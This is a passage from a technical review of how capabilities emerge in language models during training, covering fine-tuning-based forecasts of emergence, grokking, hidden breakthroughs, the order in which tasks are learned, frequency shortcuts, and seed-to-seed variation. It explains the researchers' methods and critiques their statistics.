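where *b* is the score from guessing and *s* is the slope. The elbow *E* is the loss at which the score leaves the floor, and they treat that as the point of emergence.

After fine-tuning, performance still stayed flat and then rose as loss fell, but the rise began at a higher loss, so weaker models could now do the task. The shift was the same for models of different sizes with the same loss, and it grew with more fine-tuning data. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full training set shifted the starting point so far that every checkpoint in the study was already past it.

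The regularity of this shift suggested a way to forecast emergence. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion checkpoints on subsets of different sizes and fitted the position of the elbow as

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *α* and *c* are constants to fit. Then they ran the curve backwards, to a *D* as small as the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of where untuned models will emerge, made from models that score close to chance. The 7- and 13-billion models, which do emerge, supplied the true answer.

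| Task | Error of the prediction (nats of loss) | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times ahead |

Snell and colleagues counted any prediction within 0.1 nats as a success (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). That may be a loose margin, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate trial on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models and predicted emergence at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Under the Llama 2 scaling law, reaching that loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no model of that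 size to test the prediction.

The forecasts are also fragile. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, almost ten times the tolerance. The forecasts also extrapolate to only four times the compute, while OpenAI has reported a thousandfold extrapolation for tasks where models were already improving.

Still, the method is useful for comparing training data. OpenLLaMA exists in two versions that differ only in their training text, and the second emerges earlier on MMLU. Snell and colleagues correctly predicted this from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone, before either version at that size scored above chance.

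### Better prompts moved the elbow very little

On MMLU, Snell and colleagues found that the better prompts they tried were not enough to bring out an ability the model might already have. Giving the model five worked examples instead of none had no meaningful effect on the elbow. *Prefix tuning*, which trains a few artificial inputs to put in front of the question and leaves the model's parameters alone, had no meaningful effect either. The researchers did not try prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which might do more.

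But prefix tuning did raise the scores of models already past the elbow. With a steeper climb from the same starting point, those models would reach a fixed accuracy, such as 35%, earlier. So changing the prompt can shift the date of emergence if a threshold defines that date, even when the elbow stays in the same place.

Even very restricted changes to the parameters moved the elbow. *LoRA* adds a matrix built from a small number of vectors to each of the model's weight matrices. Its most restricted form (rank 1) uses a single pair of vectors per weight matrix, and it moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did.

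Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning surfaces an ability the model already has or speeds up learning that was still to come. Even if the ability was already there, it may have needed more than a small change to the model, because they deliberately scaled the LoRA updates to match the size of those in full fine-tuning. The curves do rule out that fine-tuning taught the whole task from scratch, so pretraining must first supply something the task needs. Checkpoints weaker than the *shifted* elbow stayed at floor performance after the same training, apart from small gains that Snell and colleagues attribute to tricks such as learning the most common answer.

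### Grokking

Looking inside a network could help show whether an ability exists before it appears in the network's output. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small networks trained on tables of made-up arithmetic. Some of these networks went from chance to perfect scores on unseen examples long after they had memorised the training set.

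In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data (*epochs*).

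The finished network really does treat the numbers as positions on a circle. It turns each input into sines and cosines, combines them with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each candidate answer *c* a score made of terms like

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

Each term is largest when *c* is the right answer. One slow wave would barely separate the right answer from the adjacent one, since with *k* = 1 they score 1 and 0.998. The network uses five faster waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the adjacent one about −2.

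Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five waves made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They used two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly ahead of a sudden change in behaviour. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five waves are kept in its output. It falls as the mechanism becomes good enough to work alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums with those five waves removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

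| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the general method while its test score hardly moved, because the memorised answers, which are no use on unseen sums, still contributed to its output. They were removed by *weight decay*, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters. The general method needs smaller parameters than the memorised table, so weight decay pushes the network to drop the table, and the test score jumps as the table disappears. Test accuracy would date the ability to roughly epoch 10,000, thousands of epochs after the mechanism began to form.

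This is a clean demonstration of hidden progress, but Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. They had to know the five waves before they could measure them, and they knew them only from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. It still names grokking as the setting where the approach has worked most completely.

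It is uncertain how far this result applies to large language models. The networks in this study grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. With enough training data, their loss on the training sums and the unseen ones fell together, with no long delay between them. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so a model has much less chance to memorise everything first and generalise later. But grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They trace it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters. This suggests that the delay depends at least as much on the training set-up as on the task.

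### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

The test loss eventually drops visibly in grokking, but the loss in ordinary pretraining may show no sudden drop because it averages over so many tokens. If a model learns a thousand small skills, each suddenly but at different times, the average loss declines smoothly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to undo this averaging. Splitting the loss by token is the obvious start, but it doesn't go far enough, since one token may depend on several skills. So they also split it by direction. Training moves the model through a space with one dimension per parameter, and they pick out directions in this space along which the loss curves most sharply. Let *g* be the gradient of one token's loss and *d* the change in the model's parameters between two checkpoints. The share of the token's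 change in loss that belongs to a direction *b* is then approximately

$$(g \cdot b)\,(d \cdot b)$$

or in words, how steeply the token's loss slopes along *b*, times how far the model moved that way. (The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature.) Adding up these shares gives each token one loss curve per direction, and a clustering program then groups tokens whose curves look alike.

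The researchers tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but did not isolate *carrying*, the step where a 1 passes to the next column. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. The sharpest bend came after step 1,000, when the average loss had gone flat, in 35.5% of the POLCA groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

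Both comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is. POLCA sorts the tokens again for every direction, so it produces many more groups, and the best of many groups will tend to look purer than the best of a few. The formula for a "breakthrough" picks the point of greatest acceleration in a curve. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 35.5% is evidence that the bends came late, but not that they were sharp. The curves that Kangaslahti and colleagues plot do look abrupt, but they are selected cases.

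In a second model, with 40 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label, refined by hand.

These breakthroughs differ from emergence in the sense of a task score passing a threshold. The total loss on the same tokens stays smooth, so the model's behaviour need not change suddenly when its loss along one direction does. But the finding suggests that a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that the underlying learning was gradual. Testing this in a large model would be hard, because Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 training steps, and the published checkpoints of large models are much further apart.

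### Late learning, late access or a strict test

When a model scores well on a task only late in training, it may have learned the skill late, it may have had the skill earlier but been unable to use it under the test conditions, or the test may have been strict. Lowering the threshold or using a continuous metric will show whether the test was strict. Fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint can reveal a skill that the model had but could not use. If the checkpoint still performs no better than guessing after both checks, late learning is the most likely explanation.

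Strict scoring alone does not explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because Snell and colleagues, like Du and colleagues before them, still saw it when they measured the probability of the correct answer. Models between the shifted elbow and the ordinary one fail when prompted but succeed after fine-tuning, so late access may explain their failure. Models weaker than the shifted elbow fail either way and seem not to have learned enough yet. A single benchmark can therefore give a late date for two reasons, which apply to different checkpoints.

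The weakness of this procedure is that fine-tuning can also teach the model the ability being tested. The more examples it takes to bring out an ability, the weaker the evidence that the model had it beforehand. The same problem arises when models begin to report their own states only late in training.

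## The order in which tasks are learned during pretraining

Researchers can compare the order in which different models learn the same tasks if they fix the threshold, prompt and scoring rule. Liu and colleagues did this to test the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, their term for the idea that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, even though nobody sorts the training text by difficulty. If the hypothesis is right, a task that combines simpler tasks will not emerge before them, different models will learn tasks in a similar order, and tasks that a model represents in similar ways will have similar learning curves.

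### Ninety-one small tasks

The test suite has 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its *-ing* form, translating a word, naming a country's capital and doing short sums. Another 38 composite tasks chain such operations. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" involves putting it into the *-ing* form and then converting it to uppercase, and turning "hola" into "olleh" involves translating it into English and then reversing it. Liu and colleagues built the chains themselves, so they knew the components of each one in advance, but they don't claim that a model carries out the task in those steps.

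The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Besides OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, they include several sizes of Pythia, an older open family, and two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project. Amber learned mostly from ordinary text, and Crystal from a mixture with much more code. Liu and colleagues followed most of the models over the first trillion tokens, but the Pythia runs stop at 300 billion. Every prompt included worked examples, and every answer had to match the expected one exactly.

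The tasks emerged in roughly this order:

| Group of tasks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Changing case, simple pronouns, finding a fact in a passage | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who is "she"? | Alice |
| Word forms and simple logic | run | running |
| Translation and world knowledge | Afghanistan (capital) | Kabul |
| Multistep arithmetic and harder composites | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |

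Some of the tests are so short that the point at which a model appears to learn an individual task is unreliable. Each of the basic logic tasks has only 12 questions, with answers such as "true" or "false". A model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least ten right and passing an 80% threshold. If its guesses change from one checkpoint to the next, it has about a one in three chance of passing at least once in 20 checkpoints. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, requiring the score to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, and found that the models still learned the tasks in similar orders.

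### How closely the models agree

Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose *n* tasks all emerge at different times, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between task *i*'s place in one model's order and its place in another's. The correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If two models learn five tasks in the same order, except that the first two are swapped and the last two are swapped, the correlation is 0.8.

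With a threshold of 80%, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 despite their different training data. Correlations were sometimes higher between models of similar size than between models from the same family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

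The number of models in the study is unclear. The text describes nine, which would make 36 pairs, but the table of correlations has ten models and 45 pairs because it adds a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A supplementary analysis uses nine models, and some of its comparisons cover up to 107 tasks, more than the 91 listed. These discrepancies probably don't affect the overall result, but they make it harder to reproduce.

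A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learns as tied for last place. Two models that fail the same tasks will therefore appear to learn tasks in a similar order, even if they learn the rest in unrelated orders. If both models failed the same 12 of the 91 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the correlation would still average about 0.34. With 30 unlearned tasks, it would average about 0.69.

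Twelve is a realistic number of failed tasks, because most tasks that required spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training. The weakest models probably failed many more. So a correlation of 0.81 reflects agreement both about which tasks are too hard and about the order in which models learn the rest. Liu and colleagues tested only whether the correlation differs from zero, which can't separate the two.

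Wang's reanalysis of the released data is a partial check. It measures how often two models agree on which task in a pair was learned first, leaving out ties and tasks that never reach the threshold. It covers 29 tasks in four training runs: Amber, two OLMo 2 models and a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that is not in the original study. With a threshold of 50%, only 95 of the 406 pairs of tasks had a usable order. On average over those pairs, the models agreed about 82% of the time, compared with 50% if their orders were unrelated.

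Wang also ranked the tasks by the average height of each learning curve, which requires no threshold and is higher for tasks that improve early. All 406 task pairs had a usable order, and the models agreed on about 87% of them. Much of that agreement is unsurprising, since composite tasks are usually harder than simple ones. But the models also agreed on 78% of the pairs of simple tasks that don't depend on each other. I think this is fairly good evidence of a shared order, though with many local exceptions.

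The shared order is much weaker under relative thresholds:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy above 80% for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Four-fifths of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

*(Nine models, 36 pairs.)*

Liu and colleagues suspect that the drop occurs because weak models pass too early. It may also occur because almost every task eventually passes a relative threshold, which breaks up the large tie for last place. In that case, some of the agreement under absolute thresholds came from that tie. Either way, the evidence supports a common order in which models become able to do tasks, but gives much less support for a common order in which they finish improving at them.

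### Composite tasks and their components

The implicit curriculum hypothesis also predicts that composite tasks will emerge after their components. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than any of its components. In 19 it emerged before one component (a "weak inversion"), and in 3 before both (a "strong inversion"). The total of 76 is puzzling because the list has only 38 composites.

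If a composite and its two components emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time, and it would come first in about 25 of the 76 cases instead of 3. The result is well above that baseline, but the counting rule raises it by treating ties as the expected order. The rule also counts a composite that a model never learns as a success, since it can't emerge before its components.

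In Wang's main set of 29 tasks, components emerged before or at the same checkpoint as their composites in 63–69% of comparisons, depending on the threshold. When Wang removed the ties, the component came first in only 25–28%. On the face of it, composites usually emerged before their components when the checkpoints could separate them.

However, most of these inversions seem to come from the design of the tests. At one OLMo 2 checkpoint, the model scored 81% on a composite that asks for a first letter in capitals, but 7% on the simple first-letter task. Wang attributes such cases to simple tasks having stricter answer formats than the composites that supposedly depend on them. All three strong inversions that Liu and colleagues found also involve the first-letter task. In addition, six of the 20 composites in Wang's main set include a step that adds nothing, such as reversing a single letter.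 These six account for 14 of the set's 46 links between a composite and a component.

Wang then asked whether these dependencies help explain why different models learn tasks in the same order. If a model needs the *-ing* form before it can produce "RUNNING", every model should learn those two tasks in that order. The order of "RUNNING" and an unrelated task, such as translating "hello" into French, should be less consistent across models.

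At first the data seem to support this. Models agreed more often on the order of a composite and its component than on the order of two unrelated simple tasks. But that comparison mixes up dependency with difficulty, because a hard task will tend to come after an easy one whether or not it depends on it. Wang therefore kept the composite fixed. For each composite *c*, the contrast is

$$\Delta(c) = \bar S_{\text{components}} - \bar S_{\text{other simple tasks}}$$

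where each $\bar S$ is the average rate at which models agree on the order of *c* and a simple task. A positive contrast means that models agree more about a composite's own components than about other simple tasks.

| Way of dating the tasks | Extra agreement, compared with pairs of simple tasks | Extra agreement with the composite held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Average height of the curve | +0.128 | +0.029 |
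| Accuracy above 50% | +0.079 | +0.052 |
| Steepest rise in the curve | +0.278 | −0.068 |

*(Wang's main set of tasks. A value of 0.1 means ten percentage points more agreement.)*

The extra agreement shrinks on the first two measures and changes sign on the third. When Wang resampled the composites, the plausible range included zero for the average-height and steepest-rise measures. The negative result is the least reliable of the three, because most of its pairs come from comparing only two models, and leaving out the smaller OLMo 2 model turns it slightly positive. The small positive result for average height stays positive when any one model is removed.

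This weakens the claim that dependencies between skills produce the common order, but doesn't disprove it, partly because models already agree on about 86% of the unrelated pairs, which leaves little room for dependencies to increase agreement. Four training runs is also a very small sample. The reanalysis doesn't affect the findings that the order is similar across models and that a task's internal representation is linked to its learning curve.

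Composite tasks might also appear late because their answers tend to have more tokens. Tokenizers usually split unusual strings such as "GNINNUR" into more pieces than ordinary words, and exact-match scoring requires every piece to be right. A model could therefore produce "running" long before "GNINNUR", even if it had no difficulty reversing and capitalising. Comparing composite and simple tasks whose answers have the same number of tokens would test this.

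### Predicting learning curves from internal representations

Liu and colleagues tested the link with internal representations using *function vectors*, which summarise a model's internal activity while it performs a task. They gave a model prompts with worked examples, kept only the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged its activations at the last position before the answer. They used the activations of a whole layer for most models, but for the largest OLMo 2 model they used the outputs of a few *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text.

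Two tasks count as similar if their vectors *v* are close together:

$$K(v_i, v_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by *σ*. Liu and colleagues then hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the others:

$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\,a_j(t), \qquad w = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k_c$$

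Here *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the accuracy on task *j* at time *t*, *K* holds the similarities among the known tasks, and *k*꜀ holds their similarities to the hidden one. The small constant *λ* keeps the weights *w* from becoming extreme. The prediction is a weighted sum of the other curves, with weights that stay the same throughout training and tend to be largest for the tasks most similar to the hidden one.

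Liu and colleagues made these predictions for 26 composites, leaving out tasks whose scores hardly changed. The average *R*² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the prediction for translating French into capitalised English was off by less than 2 points on average. The prediction for translating English into capitalised French only partly matched the shape of the true curve, with an *R*² of 0.51.

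The *R*² in this study is a squared correlation, so it measures whether two curves have the same shape, regardless of their height. A prediction that was always half the true accuracy would have an *R*² of 1. The average error is therefore more informative here. When Liu and colleagues repeated the predictions using only simple tasks, *R*² fell for most models but rose for two, while the average error grew for all nine, by about 13 points. Composite tasks evidently have something in common that their components don't capture.

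The method's success may be fairly mundane, because the suite contains many closely related tasks. Translating a word and capitalising it is very similar to translating it and lowercasing it, so the two tasks could easily have similar vectors and similar curves. Almost all the curves also rise during training, so even a plain average of the other tasks' curves would have some success. Comparing the method with that average would show how much the function vectors add.

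The method can't forecast a new ability either, because computing the function vector requires correct answers from the model. It can only reconstruct how a model acquired a skill it already has. It does provide evidence that the order of learning has some connection with how the model represents tasks, which test scores alone could not.

### Frequency, position, value

A task's score can also rise before the model has learned the task, because a shortcut happens to give right answers. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. One shortcut is to pick the country that the training text mentions more often, which is France. Another is to always pick the first country in the question, or always the second. A model that has learned the task compares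 the areas and answers Brazil.

At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a formula to the model's choices:

$$P(\text{choose } e_1) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{\text{mentions of } e_1}{\text{mentions of } e_2} + \beta_2 \log\frac{\text{value of } e_1}{\text{value of } e_2}\right)$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the first and second countries in the question, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. They asked every question in both orders, so a preference for a country can't masquerade as a preference for a position. That leaves *β*₀ to capture position. They then removed each of the three parts in turn and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices. The part whose removal did the most damage is the *dominant* one at that checkpoint.

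OLMo 2 32B was tested on nine comparisons, including the areas of countries, the birth years of people and the endowments of universities. Each comparison had one version asking for the larger value and one asking for the smaller, giving 18 tasks. At the first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the main influence on the model's answers in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine tasks asking for the smaller value, where the more famous name is usually wrong, so the early preference for frequent names is unlikely to reflect partial knowledge of the answer. Later in training, position tended to become the main influence, followed by value. Some tasks skipped a phase, and some never reached the value phase, but the phases that appeared mostly followed this order.

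On the areas of countries, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models went from relying on frequency to relying on position, and continued to do so for the rest of pretraining. The 13-billion model began to rely on area at about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model at about 400 billion.

These phases can badly mislead a date based on the first checkpoint above a threshold. Countries that the text mentions often tend to be large, so a model that picks the more frequent name beats chance on questions about the larger country. When it switches to position, its accuracy falls back towards 50%. The accuracies that Chan and colleagues publish for each checkpoint make it possible to compare two dates for a threshold of 65%:

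| OLMo 2 model | First checkpoint above 65% | Above 65% from then on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5 billion tokens | never | 60.9% |
| 7 billion | 5 billion tokens | never | 64.7% |
| 13 billion | 9 billion tokens | 999 billion tokens | 74.4% |
| 32 billion | 84 billion tokens | 302 billion tokens | 84.5% |

If learning is dated to the first checkpoint where the score passes the threshold, the two models that never learn the task seem to learn it first. If the score has to stay above the threshold, the order reverses, and the dates for the two larger models are close to when the formula shows them starting to use the areas.

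Chan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the phases by training models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of text, seen twice. These models were too small to learn the task from ordinary text, so the team mixed in sentences that stated correct comparisons. The amount made no difference to the frequency phase, which peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000 in every run. It did decide what came next:

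- With no such sentences, or with 0.01% of the text, the models stayed in the position phase.
- With 0.1%, they passed through a short position phase and began to use the true values at about step 2,500.
- With 1%, they went straight from frequency to the true values within the first 1,000 steps.

In another run with 1%, the team withheld a fifth of the country pairs from the added sentences. The models came to use the true values about as much on the withheld pairs as on the others, so they had not simply memorised the comparisons.

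The frequency phase depended on how unevenly the text mentioned different countries. In the OLMo 2 training text, China appears about 441 million times and Luxembourg about 7 million. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, such as by removing a good deal of American politics, so part of the effect could come from the change in topics. There was no such intervention for the large OLMo 2 models, so the evidence that uneven mentions cause their frequency phase is only indirect.

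### Common words before longer phrases

Models also rely on frequency early in training when they predict ordinary text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to explain the probability each model gave to a word in a natural sentence using three quantities: how common the word is overall, how often it follows the previous four words (its *5-gram* probability), and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

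Three phases appeared in every model. In the first, the predictions increasingly followed how common each word was. At the peak of this phase, word frequency, the previous four words, and closeness of meaning together explained 86–98% of the variation in the model's predictions. In the second, the influence of word frequency fell and the influence of the previous four words rose. In the third, the changes slowed. Closeness of meaning mattered from early in training until the end.

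To test whether this sequence depends on the transformer design, Michaelov and colleagues trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. Transformers can look back at each earlier token, while Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text. All three kinds of model went through the same phases, and from step 80 onwards their predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and saw only about 2 billion tokens, so this comparison covers only small models early in training.

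The results suggest that predicting the next word may itself cause a model to go through these phases, whatever its design. But the phases describe average predictions over many words, and moving from one to the next doesn't make a model able to do a particular task. The phases therefore don't show that models learn translation, logic and arithmetic in a fixed order. They are loosely connected with capability, since the larger Pythia models began to outscore the smaller ones on standard benchmarks during the last phase, when simple word statistics explained less of their behaviour.

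Every model went through the phases in the same order, but at different times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, whereas the larger of two GPT-2 models entered later. Measuring time in tokens instead of training steps didn't remove the differences, because models trained on the OpenWebText dataset generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they saw only about a quarter as much text per step.

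What a model learns before it sees ordinary text can also change when it learns a task. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They tested it on 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues' suite. Its average accuracy reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the same model needed without logic training. That figure is somewhat fragile, because the model without logic training ended at 77.3%, so it had apparently reached 80% and then declined. The choice of tasks also favours early symbolic training, since Cheng and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with such training reached 80%.

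A model trained first on strings of nested brackets reached the same final perplexity as the one trained first on logic, 11.07, but averaged 80.3% on the tasks, compared with 87.4% for the logic model. Two models of the same size can therefore predict text equally well but differ in which tasks they can do. Cheng and colleagues report average accuracy, so their results don't show whether the early logic training changed the order in which the model learned the tasks or helped it learn them all earlier.

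## Why the same task emerges at different times in different training runs

Two models with the same design, trained on the same text, can learn a task at different times, or one may never learn it. Their training runs differ only in the *seed*, the random number that determines a model's initial parameters and often the order in which it sees the text. Most of the emergence times discussed so far come from a single run at each model size, so they can't show how much the seed affected them.

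### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on two tasks, using 200 random seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting from one number to another. For addition, the models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. To make this learnable, the team labelled the positions of the digits and had the models write the answer backwards. For counting, the sequences had up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

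At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, more of the runs landed in the high cluster. If *p* is the share of successful runs, the average score is

$$\text{mean} = p\,\mu_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{failure}}$$

where each *μ* is the average within a cluster. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share of successes rises steadily over four model sizes:

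| Model size | Successful runs | Average score | Median run | Chance that a series with one run per size first succeeds here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 29% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 15% |

The average climbs by 18 points at a time, while the median run jumps from 0 to 90%. A developer who trains one model per size could see the capability emerge at any of the four sizes, or at none of them 4% of the time. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 also come from series with one model per size, though nobody knows whether models that large vary as much between seeds.

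The real results for addition looked similar. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs rose more gradually. The exception was that successful runs appeared abruptly when the models went from two layers to three, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. On counting, every one-layer model failed the long test, regardless of width, despite near-perfect scores at the lengths it was trained on. Some runs can therefore succeed at a size well below the one at which most runs do.

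When single seeds are followed across model sizes on the counting task, performance jumps suddenly for seed 93 and follows an almost straight line for seed 205. These are the most extreme of 250 seeds. The same seed produces unrelated initial parameters in models of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws.

A larger model can even have a lower chance of success. On the counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as the models got wider. The average among runs that scored above 50% kept improving, so the dip came from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded.

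### Checking that the scoring rule did not create the clusters

Exact match could create two clusters on its own, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the runs by the largest loss on any token in the answer:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\max_i\, L_i(x)$$

Here *X* is the set of test sums and *L*ᵢ is the loss on the *i*-th token of the answer, given the correct tokens before it. The score has no cutoff, so it changes gradually with the model's probabilities. It uses the largest loss because errors are rare, and an average over all the digits would hide them.

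For example, suppose one model gives 99.9% probability to the right digit at 39 of 40 positions and 1% at the other. A second model gives 89% to the right digit at all 40. Both have about a 1% chance of getting the whole sum right, and their average losses are almost the same. But the largest loss at any position is 4.6 for the first model, which can't do one of the steps, and 0.12 for the second, which usually gets each step right.

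The two clusters remained under this measure, so the cutoff in exact match cannot be the whole cause. This is also evidence against the idea that all runs make small errors that add up over a long answer, with the size of the errors varying gradually from run to run. If that were the cause, the largest loss would vary gradually too.

The check doesn't rule out the possibility that the test's threshold causes the split between runs. If some runs could add numbers of up to 38 digits and others up to 42, the first group would fail a 40-digit test and the second would pass, even though they differ only slightly. Evidence from tasks without such a length limit is therefore important.

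### Multiple choice and grammar

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from the trained half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reset the weights of its final attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random seeds for each mixture.

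With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%. With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored about 25% or better. Guessing earns 25%, so a score of 0% means the model wasn't giving valid answers. The split is mainly between runs that relearned the answer format and runs that didn't, so it is weak evidence of when a model acquires the knowledge MMLU tests.

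The loss on MMLU answers also clustered across runs (*p* < 0.001 in a test for more than one peak), while the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak. The MMLU clusters therefore don't simply reflect some runs being better trained overall. This is evidence against the view that pretraining loss determines when an ability appears, at least for answer formats.

The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did not split at the 10% mixture. All of them scored around chance or better. The team attributes this to the model's size, but it trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so the extra training may explain some of the difference.

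For the grammar task, the team trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, moving the *main* auxiliary verb to the front or moving the *first* one. The rules give different results on the test sentences. For example, moving the main auxiliary correctly turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

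When 90% of the sentences that models only had to copy favoured the correct rule, three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Each larger model applied one rule consistently, but they didn't all apply the same one. The models that scored 0% had learned a different solution that also fits their training questions, so training them longer may not help.

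### Attention patterns and induction heads

These experiments show that runs differ, but not what changes inside a model when it succeeds. A likely place to look is *attention*, the part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several *attention heads*. At position *i*, a head assigns a weight *s*ᵢⱼ to each position *j* up to and including *i*, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is the weighted sum

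$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\,v_j$$

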